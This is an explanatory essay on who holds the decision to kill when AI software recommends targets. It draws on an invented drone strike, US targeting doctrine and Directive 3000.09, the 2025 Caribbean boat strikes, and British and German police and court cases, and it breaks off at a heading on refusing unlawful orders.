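# Who decides to use lethal force when an AI recommends the target

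## How a strike is decided and where an AI recommendation enters

Targeting means choosing people or objects to attack and matching a weapon to each. In a modern armed force, analysts identify a possible target, lawyers advise on it, a commander permits the attack, and a pilot, gunner or drone crew carries it out. Several forces now use software that searches surveillance data and proposes targets. This software has intensified an old disagreement among soldiers and police officers over who in the process decides to kill.

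Such software is in daily use. The US military runs the Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform from Palantir, in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the first days of the 2026 strikes on Iran, US forces hit more than 2,000 targets, half of them within 24 hours, and used AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That figure shows the volume of work but not how many targets the software proposed, and planners had presumably prepared many of them well in advance.

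### One strike, step by step

The following strike is invented and simpler than most real ones. At 09:10 a drone is circling farmland from which someone fired rockets at a town the night before. A sergeant watching the video sees two men lift long tubes from a white lorry beside a barn. He reports this to a target analyst at brigade headquarters. She compares the lorry with footage from the night before and with intercepted radio traffic, concludes that it belongs to the rocket team, and proposes it as a target.

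A second analyst checks her work. He confirms whether it is the same lorry, whether the barn or the house next to it is on the no-strike list (the register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites), and who lives there. A weapons specialist picks a small missile and estimates that the blast will reach the barn but not the house, and that no civilian is likely to die if the yard stays empty. The brigade's legal adviser, who has no vote on the strike, reads the file and tells the commander that the attack would be lawful on those facts.

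The approver, the person whose consent the attack needs, is a colonel. Her superiors have given her engagement authority, the power to order or permit attacks, over targets like this. At 09:34 she approves an attack on the lorry, provided it is still in the yard and nobody else has come near. An air controller passes the clearance to the drone's crew. The pilot is the shooter, the person who will release the missile. A sensor operator beside him keeps a laser on the lorry to guide the missile.

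At 09:41, with the pilot ready to fire, a boy on a bicycle turns into the yard. The sensor operator sees him first, and the pilot holds fire. The colonel or the controller could also have stopped the attack if either had been watching the video. Four minutes later the boy has gone and the pilot fires. The missile is in the air for about twenty seconds, and for most of that time the crew could still divert it into an empty field by moving the laser. Afterwards an analyst studies the video to judge what the missile hit.

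Targets that planners pick days or weeks ahead get more thorough checks. The US Joint Chiefs' manual on developing targets is 230 pages long and includes a warning, in bold type, that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

In a second version of this case, the brigade has software that produces AI recommendations, which are proposals to treat a person or object as a target. The software combines the drone video with radio intercepts and a record of old launch sites. At 09:02, eight minutes before the sergeant would have noticed anything, it marks the lorry as a probable rocket carrier, with a confidence score of 0.87 out of 1, and places it third on a list of forty. The target analyst now starts by reviewing a proposal instead of making one. She may override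 the software by removing the lorry from the list or by proposing a vehicle that the software rejected.

Machine output can also enter later in the sequence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists comparing courses of action, allocating resources and calculating the effects of a particular weapon among the possible uses. A US defence official has described a further step, in which a generative AI system might rank a list of targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the result (Genetic Literacy Project, *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions*, 2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de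 ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Software may therefore have supplied the identity of the lorry, its place in the queue and the estimate of civilian deaths before the file reaches the colonel.

### Four decision rights

All of this is called "the decision", which makes it hard to see what people disagree about. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a paper on the economics of organisations, offers a helpful scheme. It divides decisions into four parts: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which ones go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how people performed and rewarding them accordingly). Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies and charities survive even though the people who run them are spending other people's money. Part of their answer was that these organisations keep ratification and monitoring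 in different hands from initiation and implementation. For example, the manager who proposes and builds a factory does not also approve the plan and evaluate the results.

In a strike, the four steps become four decision rights, each a recognised power to make a particular choice. Monitoring is slightly broader here than in Fama and Jensen, who meant a review of performance, because it includes the power to stop an attack under way.

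| Decision right | Without an AI recommendation | With an AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Propose (initiation) | Target analyst | Software proposes; the analyst adopts or drops the proposal |
| Approve (ratification) | Colonel, on the analysts' file and legal advice | Colonel, on a file that contains machine output |
| Carry out (implementation) | Pilot and sensor operator | Pilot and sensor operator |
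| Monitor (monitoring) | Colonel, controller and crew, any of whom can stop the attack | The same people |

Formally, the only right that passes to the software is the right to propose a target, and an analyst still handles its proposals before they reach the colonel. Defenders of current US practice cite this point. A commentary in Global Security Review describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders take the final decision. That is a fair account of who holds which right. Whether the colonel also has real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, depends on what she can find out.

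A strike differs from the company model in two ways. First, the crew both carries out the attack and can stop it, a combination that the organisations Fama and Jensen describe try to avoid. It makes sense here because the crew has the last look at the yard. Second, shareholders who lose money on a bad factory can replace the board, but the family in the farmhouse has no place in the process, and a review after the impact comes too late for them. The power to stop an attack before it lands therefore has to provide much of the protection that monitoring provides in a company.

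### Decision-support systems, semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons

The software in the example never releases a weapon, and US policy treats it differently from machines that do. The governing text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update to the directive within 90 days.

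Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons belong to this category too, because they choose and attack targets on their own, although a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in at the end, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. Fire-and-forget missiles can qualify as semi-autonomous if their crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

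A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) contains the complaint that nobody has made clear how tightly bound such a group must be. The complaint is right about size, area and time, which the definition doesn't specify, but less right about breadth, because the glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets and even a single model of tank.

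The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend it to do, so the same weapon can fit both. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. An Altius can fly a whole mission while its operator merely supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. Used that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the categories to the phrases common in public debate: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The primer adds that US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

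Decision-support systems fall outside this scheme because the directive does not define them and excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues define them broadly, following the management literature, as sets of model-based procedures for processing data and judgements to help people make decisions. In targeting, that means software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades, such as programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always give the same answer for the same input. The newer systems learn patterns from large bodies of data, and their users often cannot trace how they produced an output. Partly for this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which assumes that the software helps.

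In the farmyard example, the directive covers neither the software that found the lorry nor the missile that destroyed it. The missile is excluded because the directive leaves out munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. If the pilot had fired a missile that homed on the lorry using its own seeker, that missile would have been a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" would have applied to it. The software would still have been outside the directive unless it formed part of the weapon system.

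### The law of attack and the rules of engagement

Three duties bind those who attack in war, whatever equipment they use. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target proves to be wrong or the harm excessive. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts the three principles as binding. In the farmyard, the comparison with the previous night's footage served distinction,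 the blast estimate served proportionality, and the pilot held fire for the boy as a precaution. The Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", without specifying a rank, and it does not say who must call off an attack.

Police officers outside armed conflict work under a stricter standard, which broadly allows them to shoot to kill only to protect life.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. They must comply with the law and are usually narrower, because governments add limits for political or tactical reasons, such as a ban on attacking power stations or anything within two kilometres of a border. Some rules permit force based on identity, so once a government has declared an enemy force hostile, its own soldiers may attack anyone they recognise as a member of that force. Other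 rules permit force only against someone who is attacking or about to attack. AI recommendations matter most for the rules about identity, because the software is used to identify which side a person or vehicle belongs to.

Engagement authority starts with the political leadership, which delegates it down the chain of command. Each commander passes on part of the authority they receive and withholds the rest. The colonel's superiors might let her approve attacks on vehicles when the estimate is zero civilian deaths, require a general's approval for any attack likely to kill between one and five civilians, and leave anything above that to the defence minister. They could also withhold authority by type of target, weapon or place. If the estimated blast area had included the farmhouse, the file would have gone up to the general. The estimate, which may itself come from software, therefore determines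 who approves the strike.

Delegating the authority to approve strikes speeds up decisions. When senior commanders keep that authority, a larger staff can examine the file and the approver answers more directly to the government, but a target such as a lorry may drive off during the delay. Self-defence is the usual exception, and a unit under fire can normally shoot back without asking for approval.

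An approval can be an order or a permission. The colonel gave conditional permission, so the pilot could wait for the boy to leave without disobeying her. If she had ordered him to fire at 09:41, he could have waited only by asking her to change the order or by refusing it.

Public statements about AI and targeting tend to overlook these differences. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, recommends legislation to enshrine "the centrality of the human in making the decision". But nine people took part in the attack on the lorry before the drone launched its missile. The directive does not single out one of them as the decision-maker, since its duty of care covers those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it.

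There are five views on which of these rights (to propose, to approve, to carry out or to monitor) amounts to deciding to kill. On the first, the colonel decides by approving the strike. On the second, the pilot decides by releasing the missile. The third divides the decision between a person who approves and a person who may refuse. On the fourth, the officials who accepted the system and wrote its rules made the decision, perhaps years before anyone saw the lorry. On the fifth, a colonel who cannot check what the software reports about the lorry has the right to decide but does not actually decide.

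## The view that the commander decides

People who hold this view say the colonel made the decision in the farmyard strike when she approved the attack at 09:34. In their view, the pilot who fired eleven minutes later was carrying out her decision, whether he did it well or badly.

Supporters of this view start from the difference between killing in war and murder. A soldier who shoots an enemy usually has no personal quarrel with him. He may shoot because his state is at war and has armed him to fight, and in a war between states the law protects him from prosecution as long as he obeys the laws of war. The force belongs to the state, so the decision to use it belongs to the people the state has authorised, and their subordinates carry it out. A rifleman who chose his own enemies would be killing as a private individual. Elected governments also control their armed forces through this chain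 of authority, and they would lose control of a war if each pilot chose what to bomb. Supporters accept that soldiers may refuse unlawful orders and defend themselves, but treat both as exceptions.

### Engagement authority in US doctrine

US doctrine largely follows this view. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as "a command function" that does not belong exclusively to intelligence or operations staff. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau points out in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that the Army's manual, FM 3-60, makes commanders the final approval authority for targeting and for acceptable levels of risk. The Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) lists the six phases of the joint targeting cycle as the commander's intent,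 target development, analysis, decision, execution and assessment, so the decision is a separate phase that comes before execution.

The joint force commander, who leads all the US forces in an operation, can delegate the authority to engage urgent targets to the officer running the air campaign. That officer may pass it to the director of the air operations centre or to the head of its combat operations division. The authority can also be passed down to the aircrew, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. A crew that takes off without an assigned target may have to wait for a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft to tell them they are "cleared to target".

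The Air Force publication also has a category of sensitive targets, where an attack could seriously harm civilians or cause political trouble. Authority over some of these lies above the joint force commander. For the rest, the publication says engagement authority should go to the command post that has the best information about the situation and direct communications with the people operating the weapon.

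These passages come from an edition that the Air Force replaced on 1 May 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists new requirements on reducing civilian harm and updated procedures for targets that turn up outside the plan among the changes, so the wording on delegation may also have changed.

### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

Air defence has the clearest method for fixing in advance how much a shooter may decide. A missile crew can have less than a minute to deal with an approaching aircraft, which leaves no time to ask a general. The air defence commander therefore issues one of three weapons control orders beforehand:

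| Order | When the crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any aircraft the crew has not positively identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at aircraft the crew has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order |

Suppose the radar of an air-defense battery picks up an aircraft that does not respond to an electronic identification signal. It could be an enemy bomber or an airliner with a broken transponder. If the commander has ordered weapons free, the crew may shoot it down. Under weapons tight, the crew must wait until it knows more. Under weapons hold, it must wait even if it is certain that the aircraft is hostile, unless the aircraft attacks or a superior orders the shot. The radar picture is the same in all three cases, so the commander's order determines whether the people in the aircraft or the people on the ground whom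 the battery protects bear the risk when the picture is unclear.

The commander can choose the control order better than the crew can. If all her own aircraft have landed and civil air traffic has stopped, an unidentified aircraft is probably an enemy, and a crew watching a single radar screen may not know either of those things. The order determines whether the crew must judge if an aircraft is friendly, hostile or attacking, but the crew still has to make that judgment and can get it wrong.

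### Why holders want the commander to decide

The first reason, shown in the radar example, is that a headquarters can know more than a pilot. It can combine what the pilot's sensors show with intercepted radio traffic, older footage and liaison officers' reports on where friendly troops are. Historically, the limit was how many people were available to read it all. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts, and he favours using AI in target selection for that reason. If he is right, the software strengthens the case for letting commanders decide, because it lets them use information they already had.

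Commanders also weigh effects beyond the single shot. Under Air Force doctrine, a target matters only for what it allows the enemy to do. In one of the publication's examples, the army wants a bridge destroyed at a particular moment to trap an enemy force. A pilot overhead can tell whether he can hit the bridge, but not whether the army needs it to stand for another hour. In another example, the enemy is buying satellite pictures of US deployments from a commercial supplier before the fighting has begun. A commander, unlike a pilot, could ask the government to buy up the pictures instead of bombing the ground station that receives them.

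The remaining reason is accountability. If each of the nine people in the farmyard strike was responsible for a ninth of the decision, the family in the farmhouse would have nobody to hold to account. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, bases his view on the practice of the US Navy, which will remove a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. He argues that a commander can delegate the execution of a task but remains responsible for it.

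This is a good argument for making commanders answer for what their forces do, as the law on command responsibility does for crimes. It is weaker as an argument about who decides, because the Navy removes the sleeping captain even though she made no decision about the collision. Someone could accept everything Filler writes about her and still think the officer on the bridge chose the course.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

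A dispute within the US government shows which questions this view can settle. On 2 September 2025, special operations forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. The first strike left two of the eleven people aboard alive and clinging to the wreckage. According to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, US forces fired at them 41 minutes later. Both men died, and two more missiles sank the wreckage.

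When this came out in late November, officials had to say whether Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, or Admiral Frank Bradley had decided on the second attack. Bradley headed Joint Special Operations Command at the time and ran the mission from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Government officials described the chain of authority in The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). Hegseth was the "target engagement authority". In August he had signed an order directing special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews. He gave Bradley the go-ahead for the mission, and Bradley, after consulting his legal adviser, ordered SEAL Team 6 to attack.

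Their public accounts shifted over three months, and CBS News' *How the Trump administration's account of Sept. 2 boat strike has evolved* lists them by date. On 2 September, President Trump announced a single strike, which he said in a post was carried out "on my Orders". Hegseth said the next morning that he had watched it live. On 28 November the Washington Post reported a second strike and an order from Hegseth to kill everybody, and Hegseth called the reporting "fabricated". Trump then said that he "wouldn't have wanted" a second strike. On 1 December his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, confirmed that there had been one. She denied that Hegseth had ordered it, but said that he had authorised Bradley "to conduct these kinetic strikes". A day later Hegseth said that he had gone to another meeting before the second strike and had seen no survivors. In remarks quoted in the Washington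 Examiner's *Hegseth didn’t ‘stick around’ to see Bradley carry out second boat strike* (2025), he said that Bradley had "the complete authority" to act as he did and had made "the correct decision".

Bradley confirmed to lawmakers in early December that he had ordered the second strike, according to WPLG Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025). Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, summarised the original order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat". NBC News, as relayed by Common Dreams, similarly reported that Bradley told lawmakers Hegseth had ordered all eleven men killed because they were on an internal list of "narco-terrorists" whom US officials had determined the military could kill.

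These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hegseth may have ordered the deaths of eleven particular men without giving any order about survivors. Even if he did, he had decided only whom Bradley's forces might kill. Bradley decided, whatever the merits of that decision, to kill the two men in the water. Their survival was a new and important fact, because the Pentagon's law of war manual treats shipwrecked people as helpless and rules out attacking them. In those 41 minutes, Bradley consulted his lawyer again and judged what he saw on the video. A US official told The Intercept that he did not regard the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender", and CNN's sources said he reasoned that they might float to safety and go back to trafficking. These deliberations count against the argument that Bradley was only finishing what Hegseth had decided, much as the pilot finishes what the colonel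 decided.

No official inquiry appears to have published a finding on the question. The leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees promised to establish the facts. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began evaluating whether forces in the region followed the six phases of the joint targeting cycle, but gave no date for finishing (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle*). In August the Pentagon reported no civilian deaths in the boat strikes, a claim that government officials derided to Turse (2026, *Total Whitewash*). The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

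The officials all assumed that a superior, not the men of SEAL Team 6, had made the decision, but they disagreed about which superior. The view needs a rule for picking one person from the chain of command, and a sensible choice is the last person with engagement authority who considered the facts of the particular attack. The case raises a harder problem for the view's promise of accountability, because having one person who must answer is of little use to outsiders who don't know what happened. Officials took almost three months to name the person who ordered the second strike, and Senator Jack Reed complained that the department had left the survivors out of several briefings to Congress during that time.

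### What the view implies for AI recommendations

Bradley, who by May 2026 was head of US Special Operations Command, has since applied the same view to AI. *‘Have to be very careful’* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes him telling a conference that the commander, "the human that decides to use lethal violence", must be confident that the violence will stay within the law. He added that machines "can't be held accountable". *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that he also insisted his command does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

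On this view, an AI recommendation is one of the reports a commander uses to decide. ABC 17 News described a video about the Maven software in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this arrangement. The program identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. In the farmyard case, the colonel's file contains the confidence score of 0.87 and her analysts' opinion of it. The pilot receives the target (a lorry), its location and her conditions. Nobody has to tell him that software found the lorry, because his job is only to make sure that he is aiming at the right vehicle and that the yard is clear. If anyone overrides the software, it should be the analyst or the colonel, before the pilot receives clearance.

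This keeps the pilot from second-guessing a decision made by better-informed people. It also means that if they decided wrongly, what he sees in the yard may not correct the mistake. Suppose the long tubes are irrigation pipes. The pilot might notice the men fitting one to a pump, but if he believes that the lorry was identified from a night of intercepts and footage, he has a reason to doubt what he sees. If he had known that the identification was based largely on a score, he might have called the colonel.

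Filler argues that the commander must treat the recommendation as an input to her judgement. He considers acting on it without questioning it ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. She may not use a system at all if nobody can reliably understand how it will behave in the setting at hand. Within those limits, she could authorise even an autonomous weapon to attack certain kinds of target, but she would still be responsible after delegating the execution.

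On this view, whoever has the authority makes the decision, so no machine can take it away from the commander. That makes the view very hard to refute. A colonel who approves forty recommendations in an hour without opening the files has made forty decisions, just as she would have if she had studied each one. Filler would say that she had decided badly and surrendered her judgement, and he would hold her responsible for both. But if a commander can surrender her judgement and still count as deciding, then knowing that she decided no longer shows whether she thought about the target.

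### When the shooter knows more

A commander's knowledge is the main reason for giving her the decision, so it matters that she may know less than the shooter. The drone crew saw the boy on the bicycle and the colonel did not. Hegseth says he saw no survivors and had left for another meeting before the second strike. A larger headquarters with more sources can also be wrong. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Fecteau thinks the likely cause was outdated intelligence that missed how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound, although people had reviewed satellite images beforehand. A crew firing from far away would probably not have known better, so Minab is stronger evidence against headquarters than for shooters. Technology may also be narrowing the gap between what commanders and shooters know. General Herbert Carlisle,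 a former head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to combine data from every sensor and give it to those doing the fighting, so that "now they become the decision-makers", as Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him.

Holders of the view reply that engagement authority should move to wherever the knowledge is, and that the Air Force's test already requires this. The same publication warns that enemies will cut communications, so airmen must be ready to decide without their superiors. It also accepts that an armed drone that finds its own target may attack without a lengthy approval process. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) urges European forces to change how they delegate authority so that they can act faster. Holders of the view can therefore accept that a pilot may choose his own target. They argue that he is using authority a commander gave him, within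 limits she set, and that she can withdraw it. On this reply, the person who decides must be authorised but need not be senior.

The reply works when one person has the best information about everything that matters, but often nobody does. In the farmyard, headquarters knew more about whose lorry it was, while the crew knew more about who was standing near it. The colonel dealt with this by attaching conditions, which is probably the best a commander can do, though conditions cover only what she has thought of. Decisions about politically sensitive targets go to more senior commanders because so much depends on them, and those commanders are usually further from the people watching the screen. The person deciding on the strikes that could do the most harm is therefore likely to have the poorest view of the scene.

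If the pilot does see the men fitting a tube to an irrigation pump, every condition the colonel set is still met, because the yard is clear and the lorry is where it should be. On this view, he should hold fire, report what he sees and let her decide again. That is good advice as long as he is confident enough in what he has seen to call her, and she answers before the lorry drives away.

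## The view that the person who fires decides

Suppose the pilot, who now thinks the two men are farmers, tells the colonel about the irrigation pump and she tells him to fire anyway. If the decision is hers, he has done his part and should obey. On the view that the person who fires decides, he still has to choose, because the missile won't leave the drone until he releases it. He would be the one who killed the men, even if he said afterwards that she told him to.

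On this view, an order can oblige a driver to deliver fuel by noon, which he was already free to do, but it cannot give him a right that the person giving the order lacks. The colonel has no right to kill farmers, so whether the pilot may fire depends on facts about the men in the yard. Her order is only evidence that someone who has seen more believes they are fighters, and he has to judge how good that evidence is.

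Someone who thinks the commander decides would answer that the state's authority changes what a person may do. A bailiff with a court warrant can take furniture, which would be theft if a neighbour did it. But the warrant covers only the debtor's furniture, and supporters of the shooter's view think engagement authority is limited in the same way. It lets the pilot kill only enemies, so he needs a reason to think that his target is one. They can accept that the colonel decided to permit the attack and still hold that the pilot decided to kill.

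### Armed police in Britain

British police doctrine comes close to this view. The College of Policing, the police's professional body, sets out the rules for armed officers in England and Wales in *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013, last updated in 2023). The guidance holds each armed officer "individually responsible and accountable" for his decisions, including a decision not to shoot, and adds that nothing can absolve him. He must be able to justify himself in court on the basis of what he honestly believed at the time. The College's *Discharge of firearms* (2013) makes him accountable for every round he fires.

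A senior officer may be on the radio throughout, but in most situations the College leaves the decision to the officer with the gun. He is supposed to draw on what he can see, what he knows of the wider operation, any intelligence he has received and any authorisation from a commander. This reverses the arrangement in the farmyard, where the colonel decides, drawing on the crew's reports.

The doctrine is hardest to apply to a suspected suicide bomber. Police normally aim at the torso, but a bomber shot in the chest may still be able to press a switch. The College therefore allows a "critical shot", usually to the head, meant to incapacitate the person at once. An officer following a suspect across a station may see only a man with a rucksack, while his commander knows from an informant that there is a bomb in it. She may be unable to tell him why she is sure, because there is no time, the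 law forbids it or the source is too secret. In that case she can say "critical shot authorised".

Even these words are an authorisation, not an order. The officer may rely on them, subject to whatever else he knows, mainly what he can see. If the rucksack falls open and contains only books, he should not fire. Afterwards the commander has to justify the authorisation and the officer has to explain his response to it. The College allows one other exception, for hostage rescues, in which a commander may authorise shots even if her officers know everything she knows.

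More often, the officer will see nothing that settles the matter, and he will kill a man based on three words. Supporters can say that he still has grounds to fire, since he is trusting a trained person who has the full picture and will answer for it in court. That seems right, but it weakens their view a good deal, because the person he trusted supplied most of the judgement behind the shot.

On 22 July 2005, two officers relying on other people's information shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on an underground train in London. Surveillance officers had confused him with one of the men who had tried to bomb the city the day before. The commander said she had never authorised a critical shot, and the two officers said they had believed he was about to set off a bomb. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. If a shooter is judged by his honest belief, he is protected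 even when that belief rests on false information from others, so making him personally accountable does not ensure that anyone checks the information.

### German police laws and the order to kill

Germany's states make their own police laws, and von Berg (2016) notes that these laws differ in how they treat the deliberately lethal police shot. It is called the "final rescue shot", a term von Berg considers a euphemism. Bavaria's general police rules on firearms, the *Allgemeine Vorschriften für den Schußwaffengebrauch*, permit a shot that is almost certain to kill only when nothing else will avert a present danger to someone's life or limb. Under the accompanying instructions, *Zu Art. 66*, the individual officer must check with special care beforehand that the shot is necessary and proportionate.

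These provisions establish when such a shot is lawful, but not whether a superior can compel an officer to take one. One law in *State Police Laws 2004* (2016), apparently Berlin's, requires officers to use force when their superiors order it, with exceptions that include orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose. Hamburg's law also imposes a duty to obey, but exempts shots that are almost certain to kill. A police marksman in Hamburg can therefore refuse to take such a shot without breaching that duty, whereas under the other law his refusal would have to fall under one of the exceptions.

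Hamburg's rule lets the officer make the final decision on whether to kill, but it doesn't make the killing a private act. Fredrich's *HSOG*, a commentary on the police law of Hesse, explains that an officer there may still plead self-defence under the ordinary law, but that this plea gives him no power to use force on the state's behalf, which requires a provision of public law. German law therefore supports a personal right to refuse to kill more strongly than a personal right to kill.

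### Private Clegg's fourth shot

On the night of 30 September 1990, Private Lee Clegg of the Parachute Regiment was on patrol in west Belfast when a stolen car accelerated towards the soldiers with its headlights full on. It did not stop when a soldier shouted, and all four members of Clegg's team fired. Clegg fired three shots at the windscreen and a fourth as the car went by. The driver, Martin Peake, 17, and a passenger, Karen Reilly, 18, died.

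Magrath (1995) reports in *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder* that the trial judge accepted that Clegg had fired the first three of his four shots to defend himself or another soldier. But the judge found, on the scientific evidence, that Clegg had fired the fourth shot after the car had passed and that this shot had hit Reilly in the back. He convicted Clegg of murder for the fourth shot, which carried a life sentence.

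Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal upheld Clegg's murder conviction but thought manslaughter would have been fairer. E-lawresources' *R v Clegg* quotes the judges contrasting him with murderers who kill from an evil motive, because his duties had put him on that road with a high-velocity rifle and he had reacted wrongly to a sudden situation. They asked the House of Lords, then the highest court, whether a soldier or police officer who used excessive force in such circumstances could be guilty of manslaughter instead. The Lords unanimously said no in January 1995 and left any change to Parliament. Lord Lloyd accepted that Clegg could not have used less force, since he could only fire the rifle or do nothing. Clegg was still liable for the shot, even though the army had chosen the weapon and sent out the patrol.

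Clegg was later cleared. According to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Lee Clegg*, new evidence suggested that the fourth bullet had entered through the side of the car, and the appeal court quashed his murder conviction. He was acquitted of murder at a second trial in 1999, and RTÉ reported in January 2000 that judges had overturned his last remaining conviction, for wounding Peake. These decisions depended on the evidence and left the Lords' ruling on the law in place.

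The Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked in the House of Commons how a soldier could do the state's business and then face a murder charge for the same action two seconds later (Hansard, 1995). Supporters of the shooter's view can answer that, on the judge's findings, the car and the danger had passed in those two seconds, which only the soldiers at the roadside could have known.

A more troubling complaint is about Clegg's briefing. An opinion piece in The Independent defending him said that the patrol's purpose was to catch joyriders, but that nobody had told the soldiers, who believed they were after the IRA. If that is right, the people who briefed them held back the fact that would have best explained a speeding car. The law tends to treat such failures separately from the shooting. In *Farrell v Secretary of State for Defence*, an earlier case about soldiers who killed a man they took for a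 bomber outside a bank, the House of Lords (1979) held that negligent planning by others would not deprive the soldiers of their defence, and that they were to be judged on the circumstances in which they fired. The same approach leaves a badly briefed soldier to answer for a shot that a better briefing might have prevented.

*Clegg* is strong evidence that a soldier can be personally liable for a single shot, but the soldiers in that case were helping the police, and the ordinary criminal law applied. A soldier in a war has a defence that Clegg did not have.

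### Self-defence in the US forces

American soldiers have two kinds of self-defence, and a commander can restrict only one of them. Bagwell (2019), a retired US Army lawyer, thinks in *Individual Self-Defense in Armed Conflict* that soldiers and even some of their legal advisers confuse the two. The kind that a commander cannot restrict is a defence in criminal law. Under rule 916(e) of the court-martial rules, a soldier has a defence to a homicide charge if he had reasonable grounds to expect that someone was about to kill or gravely injure him wrongfully, and believed that he needed to use the force he did. The same test applies in Washington and in Kandahar.

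The other kind comes from the standing rules of engagement, which are policy. The Department of Defense (2023) released a version from 2005, the most recent according to Just Security. It treats a soldier's self-defence as a subset of the unit's, so unit commanders "may limit individual self-defense by members of their unit". Bagwell explains that this is the nation's right to defend itself, which the government passes down the ranks to the individual soldier, and that whoever passes it down can withhold part of it.

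A lieutenant might forbid her soldiers at a checkpoint to shoot unless she gives the word. If a man in the crowd points a rifle at a sentry and the sentry kills him, the sentry could be punished for disobeying her. But if prosecutors charge the sentry with murder, he can plead self-defence as if she had never forbidden him to shoot.

This gives the shooter a right of his own, but it covers little of the killing in a war. Bagwell describes a soldier who shoots a man planting a roadside bomb. The soldier cannot plead self-defence in the criminal sense, because the man was no immediate danger to him. Bagwell argues that a soldier who shoots a uniformed enemy aiming at him in a war between states cannot plead it either, because the enemy also has a legal right to kill him and so is doing nothing wrongful. Both soldiers would rely on rule 916(c), which justifies a death caused "in the proper performance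 of a legal duty", and that duty comes from the state. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, similarly discusses military force as a matter of public authority. The pilot over the farmyard is in no danger, so his permission to kill depends entirely on the authority the colonel passed to him.

### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

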